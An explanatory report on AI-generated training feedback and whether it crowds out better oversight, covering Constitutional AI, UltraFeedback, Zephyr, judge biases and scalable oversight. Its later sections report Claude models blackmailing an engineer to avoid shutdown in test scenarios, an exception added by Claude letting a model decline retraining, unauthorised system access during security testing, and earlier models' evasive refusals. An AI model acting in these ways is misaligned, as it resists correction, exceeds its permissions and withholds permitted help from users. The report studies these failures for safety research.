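# Whether cheap AI-generated feedback discourages the development of better oversight methods

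## What AI feedback is and three ways it could hold oversight back

AI feedback is any score, comparison or critique that an AI model writes about a model's output and that developers then use in training. It helps turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, a process in which people originally did all the judging. A model's judgment now costs less than a hundredth of a person's, which has opened this kind of research to many who could never have paid for it. But later models may learn the mistakes of the models that graded them, and a company that gets passable grades for almost nothing may see little reason to pay for better ways of checking what its models do.

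### How people's comparisons train a chat model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, because it may well reply to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of prompts with good answers, so that it learns to answer. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

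The chat model writes two or more answers to the same prompt. A person marks the better one, and the two answers with their label make up a preference pair. Developers collect thousands of these pairs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because training for a high score without limit tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates.

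Comparisons suit this work because people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves, as the researcher Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is

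P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two responses score 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller will choose the first. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same chance, since only the difference matters. Training searches for the scores that make the actual labels most probable. If three in four labellers chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

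### Handing the work to a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows this procedure, but a language model compares the answers instead of a person. This model, the judge, receives the prompt, the two answers and usually an instruction about what to look for, and picks one answer. In early versions, developers checked whether the judge gave "A" or "B" the higher probability as its next word. Judges now more often write out some reasoning before they choose. Developers then train the reward model on the judge's labels exactly as they would on a person's. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced human labels of harmful answers with labels from a model applying written principles.

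Models have taken over other jobs from people besides comparing answers. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, they now write new prompts from a few seed examples, rewrite old prompts, answer them, filter out weak answers and verify final results. Little of this worked before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, because its predecessors were too unreliable to produce or check training data.

Models have replaced people more in some tasks than in others. Lambert thinks they have largely done so in writing the example answers used before RLHF, since few people can write better ones at scale. The picture is more mixed for comparisons. Academic experiments find AI labels about as good as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This last point is more an insider's impression than a measurement, because the companies publish little about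 their mix of human and AI data. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, but people still have to build the tests and establish the right answers.

AI feedback is attractive because it is much cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI label costs less than $0.01. Bai and colleagues report that RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of labels. At those prices, 50,000 labels would cost $50,000 to $500,000 from people and less than $500 from a model. The gap should widen because human wages stay roughly flat while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling.

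According to a rule of thumb in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the difference matters. If nine in ten careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B, the formula implies a reward gap of about 2.2. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random shrinks the gap to about 1.0, but A stays ahead, and more labels make the estimate steadier. Suppose instead that careful readers would split evenly between a long answer and a short one, but an AI judge picks the long one nine times in ten. The reward model learns a false gap of 2.2, and more labels from the same judge only make its estimate of that gap more precise. If the judge does this on many pairs, the chat model learns to write needlessly long answers.

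### When the model knows more than its supervisor

Some tasks can be scored with a verifiable reward, which comes from a check that requires no opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests, a number matches the answer key, or a proof checker accepts a proof. Preferences are used for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better. A rubric, which falls somewhere between the two, is a list of criteria for a single task, often written by an expert, that a judge checks one at a time.

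All of these can be part of an oversight method, which is a procedure for telling whether a model's output or behaviour is good, including when people cannot easily tell. Scalable oversight is the research field that deals with that last, harder case. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that an oversight mechanism has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. In debate, one proposed method, two capable models argue and a weaker judge has to settle only the narrow point on which they end up disagreeing.

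A supervisor who can't do the task can't compare the model's answer with their own, so they have to judge it by indirect signs, such as a confident tone, a tidy layout or agreement with the answer key. Training then rewards those signs. Disagreement between the supervisor and the model also stops being informative, because either could be wrong.

This already happens to experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The organisers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists again, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been correct in every one of those cases. Training on the uncorrected answer key would have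 penalised the model for those correct answers. The evaluation run cost about $116, or $2.33 a problem, so a judge that solved each problem before grading it would cost as much as a cheap human label, though far less than a day of a physicist's time.

Answer keys are unreliable on easier material too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks. In three that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 cases that had been counted as model errors and traced 148 of them to bad questions, bad keys or bad grading. One automatic grader rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent expression √6P/18. For these three benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by one model, so the audit does not show how often graders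 accepted wrong answers, which could well be the more damaging mistake for training.

### Three claims inside one worry

The worry about AI feedback runs together claims about inheritance, accumulation and displacement, and they call for different evidence.

The inheritance claim is that a model learns the errors of the judge that trained it. Finding the same mistake in both is weak evidence, since both probably learned from much the same text and could have picked it up there. A convincing experiment would train two copies of one model in the same way, except that one copy's judge would have a known error, and test whether that copy makes the error more often on prompts that were not in its training data. If both copies make the error equally often, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for that kind of error.

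The accumulation claim is that when a student model goes on to judge or teach a later model, inherited errors persist or grow over successive models. Persisting and growing are different predictions, and a simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose each model inherits a fraction k of its predecessor's bias and training adds 2 points of new bias each time. If k is 0.5, the bias runs 2, 3, 3.5 and levels off at 4. If k is 1, it rises by 2 points a generation without limit, and if k is above 1, the rise gets steeper. A single round of transfer is therefore little evidence either way. Supporting the claim would take a chain of several generations in which a measured error holds steady or rises. A chain in which the error fades would count against it, especially under the conditions developers actually work in, with human data in the mix and weak outputs filtered out. Lambert's lecture calls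 the best-known version of this fear, model collapse (the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on earlier models' outputs), "an outdated worry" for roughly that reason.

The displacement claim has more to do with budgets and careers. It is that cheap AI feedback reduces investment in better supervision. This is the hardest of the claims to test, because the proper comparison is with a world in which AI labels stayed expensive. The human share of labels is a poor measure of displacement. Suppose a company buys 50,000 human labels at $5 each one year, then 60,000 at the same price plus 5 million AI labels the next. The human share drops from 100% to just over 1%, even though spending on people rises by a fifth. Better evidence for the claim would be a developer that shelved an oversight project once AI labels became good enough, or oversight research that grew slowest where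 cheap labels arrived first. Evidence against it would be rising investment in expert checking alongside AI feedback, or the use of cheap AI labour in oversight research itself. Rising spending on people may not count against the claim, because it can buy more labels of the old kind without producing a better way of checking.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier company using such protocols in production. This is equally consistent with cheap AI feedback displacing these protocols, with the methods not being ready yet, and with companies not disclosing what they use. The answer also depends on what counts as oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes Constitutional AI in its survey of the field, and on that reading some AI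 feedback is already an oversight method in commercial use. A sensible test is whether the feedback lets anyone catch errors they would otherwise have missed. An AI judge that reproduces a crowdworker's verdict for less money does not do that directly, though the money it saves might help pay for methods that do.

Any of these claims could hold without the others. A judge might pass its errors to a model, and fresh human data might then remove them from that model's successor. Errors might build up as later models imitate earlier models' answers, even if judges' verdicts transmit very little error. AI labels exactly as good as today's human ones could still displace better methods by removing the incentive to develop them, and those labels would still fail on tasks where people cannot tell good work from bad. A visibly flawed model might instead alarm its developer into spending more on supervision.

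AI feedback should be compared throughout with human feedback as it really is. People's preferences shift during labelling and with the framing of the question, as Lambert points out. Buyers of human data often throw away much of their first batches. RLHF also never had a person checking every answer, because the reward came from a model trained on people's labels. An AI judge's error rate therefore proves little until it is compared with people's error rate on the same task, and ideally on the same budget, which buys at least a hundred times as many AI labels.

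This report tests the claims against eight cases. Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preference labels that shaped many open models, show how the substitution happened. A trivia experiment shows which of a judge's errors reach the model it trains, while research on model collapse and on repeated fine-tuning tracks errors and traits over several generations. The other three cases mostly concern displacement: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that learned largely from rewards a program can check; Mercor, a company that sells expert judgment to AI developers; and an Anthropic project that set AI agents to work on oversight research.

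## Constitutional AI: replacing human harm labels with written principles

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first trained its chat models to avoid harm using an expensive method in which crowdworkers tried to bait a model into saying something harmful and then compared its replies. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues kept the baiting prompts but had a model compare the replies, guided by a few written principles. They could have mixed human and AI labels for harm, but they left out the human ones to see whether AI labels alone would work.

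### From a bad answer to a reward

The method starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it will help with almost anything. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (an invented name).

The researchers then give the model a fixed instruction to identify how its last response was harmful, unethical or illegal. In its critique, the model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They use another fixed instruction to have it rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the model now advises strongly against the idea and mentions possible legal trouble. Since the new response also answers the original question, it can be critiqued and revised again. Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle four times on each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.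 Many of the principles cover harm in general and barely differ, while a few target specific problems, such as sexism or content unsuitable for children.

Next the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful. The first revision had usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and the larger models revised almost as well without them. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the fourth round, the model generated a critique that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned children. The principle for each round was drawn at random, and this one was presumably the principle about children.

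In the second stage, RLAIF, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts. A judge, usually a plain pretrained model, compared each pair using one principle from a second set of 16. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The researchers kept the judge's probabilities instead of recording only the winner, so if the judge gave answer A a 70% probability, the label was 0.7. They trained a reward model on these labels, and the rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

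In a variant, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. The reasoning nearly always ended by naming a winner, which pushed the labels close to 0% or 100%, and the chat model then learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by restricting every label to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, lowering a label from 99% to 60% reduces the target gap between two answers' reward scores from about 4.6 to about 0.4.

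### What people still did

The AI judge made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but crowdworkers made all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels behind the reward model. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to elicit harmful responses, and a model generated the other 140,335. The researchers wrote the principles, in what they admit was a fairly ad hoc way, along with worked examples to show the models what a critique or a comparison should look like.

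Crowdworkers also judged the finished models. They held conversations in which two models answered at each turn, and picked the better reply. This gave 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. If the AI judge had also graded the finished models, the scores would not have shown any blind spot it had passed on to them. Human graders could notice such a blind spot if they did not share it.

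The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, and a 100-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The models trained with AI feedback scored better on harmlessness than the ones trained on human harm labels, and were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. When the judge reasoned before choosing, the resulting model was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. After fine-tuning on the revised answers alone, the model was still more harmful than the one trained on human harm labels, so the improvement over human labels came from adding the AI comparisons.

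Bai and colleagues also tested whether language models could judge which of two answers was better. They used 438 pairs of answers that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked. Models already got well over 90% right on the 221 pairs taken from an earlier project, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. They compared the language models with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The language models answered the pairs as multiple-choice questions and came close to the reward models when they reasoned step by step. The researchers expected models above 52 billion parameters, their largest size, to catch up.

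It is a little odd that people preferred a model trained by an AI judge that still fell short of the human standard. This is probably partly because of what the human labels had rewarded.

### An error that came from people

Anthropic's earlier models, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, were evasive. When a user asked for the best career path for a woman, one of them apologised and said it was unable to respond. After one objectionable question, a model could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. A refusal is always harmless, so workers who had to choose the more harmless reply had good reason to pick it. The researchers also suspect the format of the baiting conversations, in which workers had chosen the more *harmful* reply at each step.

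So the error in this case came from human judgment, and a stored dataset preserved it. The constitutional model was almost never evasive. When a user asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the older model refused to answer, while the new one described racial disparities in arrests, charges and sentences. This counts against the idea that AI feedback simply preserves existing judgments, because here it replaced human judgments that Anthropic had come to regard as mistaken.

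However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using AI labels instead of human ones. Before crowdworkers rated the finished models, the researchers changed the instructions, telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The old harm labels predated that change and came mostly from workers on other platforms. New human labels collected under the revised instructions might have fixed the evasiveness too.

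AI feedback made the correction cheap. At Lambert's prices, a model could redo all 182,831 comparisons for less than $2,000. The researchers said they developed the method partly to avoid new rounds of human labelling whenever the objective changed. Early instructions usually contain mistakes, and at this price a team can afford to revise them and relabel everything several times.

### "You are valid, valued, and cared for"

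Too much reinforcement learning on the AI labels made the chat model overly harsh with people who had asked harmful questions, or led it to add stock comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one over-trained model firmly rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

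This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is optimized for, whether by people or by training algorithms. It probably happened because kind answers tended to win the judge's comparisons, so the reward model gave kindness a high score, and reinforcement learning trained the model to use phrases that add kindness to any answer. The canned refusals had come about in much the same way, with crowdworkers as the judges.

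Bai and colleagues responded by rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or over-reactive answers. Using all 16 principles and softer labels also seemed to help. They report most of this as an impression from reading samples, without measurements. Reading the samples was essential because the reward model would have scored the stock phrases as an improvement.

Rewriting a principle can fix a fault that someone has noticed and can describe, but it does much less to change how the AI judge interprets the words. One principle asks for the response that sounds most like a peaceful and wise person such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Both men deliberately broke laws and went to jail for it. A judge that had learned only a sentimental version of them would reward gentle platitudes, and it would apply any new principle with the same gaps in its understanding. Bai and colleagues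 acknowledge this dependence, describing the reward model as distilling a language model's interpretations of the principles.

### Fewer human judgments, or better ones

Near the end of the paper, Bai and colleagues warn that by reducing the need for human feedback, their method makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not "thoroughly tested and observed", and that those systems may fail in unforeseen ways. A crowdworker has to read two answers to compare them, and while comparing may notice something the instructions don't cover. With an AI judge, 182,831 pairs of answers can go into training without anyone reading them.

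The researchers said they wanted to use the savings to make human supervision "more efficient, transparent, and targeted", replacing a mass of quick labels with a small amount of careful judgment. They expected that a few excellent human demonstrations of reasoning about harm would improve the method, but left this to future work. They said the approach depends on the supervising model keeping up with the model it supervises and staying aligned with what people intend. They also expected it to benefit workers, who would no longer have to spend their days getting a model to say vile things.

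The warning and the goal are compatible, because the method does not determine whether a company spends what it saves on careful human review or keeps the money.

### The constitution in 2026

Anthropic still uses a constitution, but a very different one. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that the version published in January 2026 is more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. It replaces a list of standalone principles with long explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution* that they chose this approach because narrow training can have broad side effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping, which is similar to the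 problem with the evasive models of 2022.

Claude's role has also grown. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write documents, conversations and model answers, and to rank possible responses, all of which can help train future versions. Earlier Claude models also commented on the constitution, and its author list includes "several Claude models". Previous models therefore influence both the principles and the data used to teach them, which is the loop behind the freezing worry. Askell and colleagues write that any given Claude model might turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and that people must be able to correct these before they proliferate. This is why, for now, they want Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical principles.

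*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how a model's own view can get into such data. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that a model may decline to personally carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model then never consented to objectionable retraining, no matter how many documents were used, although the technique worked for other beliefs. Lundqvist calls the evidence "highly anecdotal", and it is a single case. But Lundqvist discovered the exception only by pressing Claude for a reason after the experiment failed. Careful reading of the prompts would have caught it sooner, which is roughly what worried Bai and colleagues.

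### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It reports experiments at Anthropic on Claude 4 models that, when working as agents in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat without tool use, so in the unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about rogue AI.

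Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, mostly written by Claude, and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude resisting temptations much like those in the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with instructions that drew out ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
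| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The advice set without Claude's final rewrite | – | 19% |

The 15% is surprising, since every transcript in that dataset showed the model doing the right thing in nearly the same situation. The examples worked far better once they included good reasons for the behaviour. The advice data worked best for its size, even though the user is the one facing the dilemma. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to loosen a rule that requires human approval before automated defences can act. Claude declines to name a figure and says the decision should involve operations staff, senior management and potentially regulators.

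The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic was using for RLHF, but this worked even worse than the selection behind the 15% result. They believe the reward model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated about how an agent should behave in such situations.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training data used to reduce its own misbehaviour. For the advice set, it drafted a scenario, reviewed its own prompt and wrote an answer. A new instance of the model then rewrote the answer, given the relevant part of the constitution. That last step reduced the misbehaviour rate from 19% to about 1%. A model can therefore produce training data that is better than its own default behaviour, if it has a good written standard and a chance to revise. The researchers avoided using the more capable Claude Opus 4 to write the data because it was more prone to this kind of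 misbehaviour.

People are now less involved in individual answers than Bai and colleagues proposed in 2022. Bai and colleagues had imagined people writing the high-quality demonstrations of ethical reasoning, which now come largely from Claude. The researchers working with Claude decided what to test and checked samples for bad habits. In their notes to Claude, they complained, among other things, that too many of its imaginary users introduced themselves by name.

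### How far the training reaches

Training on scenarios that resembled the tests reduced misbehavior on those tests without improving the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Cheap AI-written data makes this mistake easy, since a team can generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling any test.

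Training on broader material generalized better. Adding a large collection of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefit of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they say a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

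Seven months later, their colleague Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some examples had occurred that summer, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security testing, for which Anthropic had deliberately switched off their cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in documents accompanying earlier models, so they had outlasted at least one round of attempts to train them away. This doesn't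 show that AI feedback passed them on, because each model could have learned them afresh from training that rewards finishing the task.

Anthropic has relied on AI feedback for longer than almost anyone, and it still funds other kinds of oversight. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside a model, and has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. It did so partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which weakens the hope in the 2022 paper that step-by-step reasoning would keep their decisions legible. But Anthropic is a weak test of whether AI feedback displaces other oversight, because it was founded around safety and employs researchers to look for these problems. A developer that adopted the same cheap labels without such a team would have much less to stop it from keeping the savings instead of spending them on other oversight.

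## UltraFeedback: how open models came to learn from AI preference labels

When Anthropic tried AI preference labels, it already had hundreds of thousands of human ones, but most university groups and small companies had almost none. By 2023 they could download capable pretrained models, but the public datasets of human preferences were small or covered a single task, such as summarising. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) addressed this shortage with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers then used them to train many open models.

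### Four answers, one judge

Cui's team collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, and had each write an answer. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a family's style would not always go with good answers.

GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate request for each answer, it wrote a critique and gave an overall score. This produced about 256,000 graded answers and 340,025 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labelled dataset in the team's comparison. At $1 to $10 a label, human labellers would have charged at least $340,000 to compare those pairs.

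To check GPT-4's judgments, three students compared 400 pairs of answers. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would match a student's verdict about a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). It matched the students' majority verdict on 68.6% of pairs.

It did worse on coding, maths and logic. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the overall results closely matched the students' verdicts. GPT-4 had called fewer ties and more losses for the model under test, so it was least reliable as a judge on questions with right answers.

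### Zephyr

Within weeks, a team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used the dataset to train a chat model. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on conversations written by GPT-3.5. Their first attempt picked up some of GPT-3.5's habits, such as opening with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences" even when someone asked how to clean a car, so the team filtered such answers out of the data.

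They then turned UltraFeedback into preference pairs, taking the top-scoring answer to each prompt as the preferred one and picking one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model because it computes scores from the chat model's own probabilities:

score of an answer = β × ln(its probability now / its probability before this training)

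Training puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The formula gives the preferred answer a 73% chance when its score is higher by 1. With Zephyr's β of 0.1, reaching that gap means changing the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Small changes to the probabilities of several hundred words can produce a factor this large, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

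Most of these training runs took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors, without any human annotation. On MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, Zephyr got 7.34, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained on a great deal of human feedback, got 6.86. On AlpacaEval, another test, Llama 2 Chat scored slightly higher than Zephyr, 92.7% to 90.6%.

Anthropic had used crowdworkers as graders, but GPT-4 graded both of these tests, so a model that had only learned GPT-4's preferences would also have scored well. Tunstall and colleagues warned that the tests might not represent real use and that they had not addressed safety.

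Lambert, one of Zephyr's developers, credits UltraFeedback with having "kickstarted the DPO revolution". *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the dataset to train much newer models, even though its labels come from a 2023 model that has long since been overtaken. The paper also reuses UltraFeedback's grading instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Perfect scores for bad answers

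Argilla, a data-annotation company, found an error in UltraFeedback when its staff sorted the preferred answers by score and read them. Some had the highest possible overall score, 10, next to a harsh critique. GPT-4 had evidently detected the faults, since it described them, but the recorded scores were wrong. Argilla first identified hundreds of cases and then about 2,000. That is under 1% of the graded answers, but an answer with a false 10 would usually be ranked first among the four for its prompt, so the error could have corrupted the preference pairs for up to 3% of the prompts.

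Tunstall and colleagues had already trained Zephyr on these scores. Argilla reports that they used the critique scores, and it found the same mismatch in Zephyr's published training data. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose answers by highest mean score, which might suggest they used the unaffected ratings of the four qualities, but Argilla's account is more convincing because the training data supports it. Argilla also reports that the research institute AllenAI used the dataset for Tülu, its family of open models, though that doesn't establish that AllenAI trained Tülu on the faulty scores.

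Argilla reported the bug and trained its own model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe, but chose the preferred answers by the average of GPT-4's four ratings. This changed the preferred answer for about half the prompts, yet the two models scored about the same. On AlpacaEval, Notus scored 91.4% and Zephyr 90.6%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34.

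Two thousand errors can't explain changed preferences on half of 64,000 prompts. Most of the change must come from GPT-4 favouring different answers when the researchers asked in two different ways, with ties also contributing. AI labels may vary little when the same question is repeated, but they can depend heavily on how it is asked. The difference barely affected benchmark results, so a developer who looked only at Zephyr's scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem. People found it by reading the data, which they could do because it was public.

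AllenAI researchers also found that UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test with published results for both Zephyr and Notus. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a similar leak of contaminated prompts from a synthetic dataset into a widely used collection of 80,000 preference pairs. When the developers removed these prompts and retrained their reward models, the models scored higher, although contamination normally inflates scores.

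*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an independent reward model to score the pairs in five open datasets. The model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them, including UltraFeedback. Agreement was about as low for HelpSteer, whose ratings come from people, so the problem is not unique to AI labels. The reward model can be wrong too, but the researchers used its scores, among other signals, to discard weak pairs. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets and beat it on key tests.

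The labels also depend on what the judge was told to look for. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with about 74% of the labels, but a scorer trained to assess safety agreed with only 45%, slightly worse than chance. Cui and colleagues had not asked GPT-4 to grade safety, and anyone who trains on the preferred answers accepts that choice, probably without knowing it.

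### Better feedback or a better teacher?

Early comparisons encouraged developers to replace human labels. Lambert lists a 2023 RLAIF paper by Lee and colleagues among work claiming that AI feedback could fully replace human data, especially for chat. Cui and colleagues describe Lee's result more cautiously, saying that AI feedback surpassed human feedback on some specific tasks.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked why training on AI feedback improved models. In the usual recipe, which Zephyr followed, GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers and the stronger GPT-4 judged the comparisons. A model could therefore improve because preference training works, or simply because it was learning from GPT-4 for the first time.

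To separate these explanations, they trained several base models in three ways on the same prompts. The first version only imitated GPT-3.5's answers. The second imitated GPT-3.5 on a tenth of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. The third only imitated GPT-4's answers. Adding GPT-4's preferences usually raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone, but imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model. When models both imitated GPT-4 and learned from its preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The pattern held when Claude replaced GPT-4. The researchers found this even though they used the same judge and instructions for training and testing, which favoured preference training.

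A simulation with 100 possible answers suggests why. The teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile for quality, and the student's on the 40th. Feedback can only rank the answers the student produces, and a weak student rarely produces an excellent one to reinforce, a problem that copying the teacher's answers avoids.

Sharma and colleagues caution against applying this to human feedback, since people can often recognise a good answer they would not have written. A language model can write the answer itself, and may do so more cheaply than it can compare two others. They also think AI feedback could work well if the student's answers were varied enough and the labels good enough.

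Much of what looked like AI supervision in Zephyr's success was therefore a smaller model catching up with a larger one. A developer whose model is already the strongest has no such teacher to copy, and better oversight methods matter most in that case.

### What AI judges overrate

A judge's preferences matter more if they consistently differ from people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked whether models favour five features more than people do: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people compared each rewritten answer with a plainer version. The researchers tested four reward models and three commercial judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

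On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The researchers built the pairs to magnify one bias at a time, so this figure is not an error rate for ordinary answers. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. They did best on lists, where they disagreed about 15% of the time, because people like lists too. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were split roughly evenly.

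Some of these preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of the Skywork pairs used to train all four reward models, the answer with a list was the preferred one in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer had a list. On the test pairs, the models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time. This gap could appear even if training did not make the preference much stronger. A reward model always picks the answer with the higher score, so even a slight bonus for lists decides a pair in which nothing else differs.

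Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labeled as worse. This lowered the average conflict to 32.5% without hurting general performance. Developers can reduce a bias cheaply, but only once they know about it, and here the evidence came from people's judgments.

### $10,000 of noise or $10,000 of bias

A small amount of human data can be more useful than a huge amount of AI data. Suppose a team has $10,000 and can buy either 2,000 human labels at $5 each or a million AI labels at one cent each. Suppose also that people pick the better answer 65% of the time on every kind of question, but the AI judge picks the worse answer 70% of the time on one kind, which makes up a tenth of the data.

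| On the blind-spot questions | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 200 | 100,000 |
| Expected votes for the better answer | 130 (65%) | 30,000 (30%) |
| Standard error | 3.4 points | 0.14 points |
| Reward gap learned | 0.6 for the better answer | 0.8 for the worse answer |

The human labels are noisy, but the chance that 200 of them fail to produce a majority for the better answer is only about 1 in 100,000. The 100,000 AI labels produce a majority for the worse answer.

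The team might never notice. If the judge is right 80% of the time on all other questions, its overall accuracy is 75%, compared with 65% for people. The AI labels would therefore look better on average, and they would be better for most of the data.

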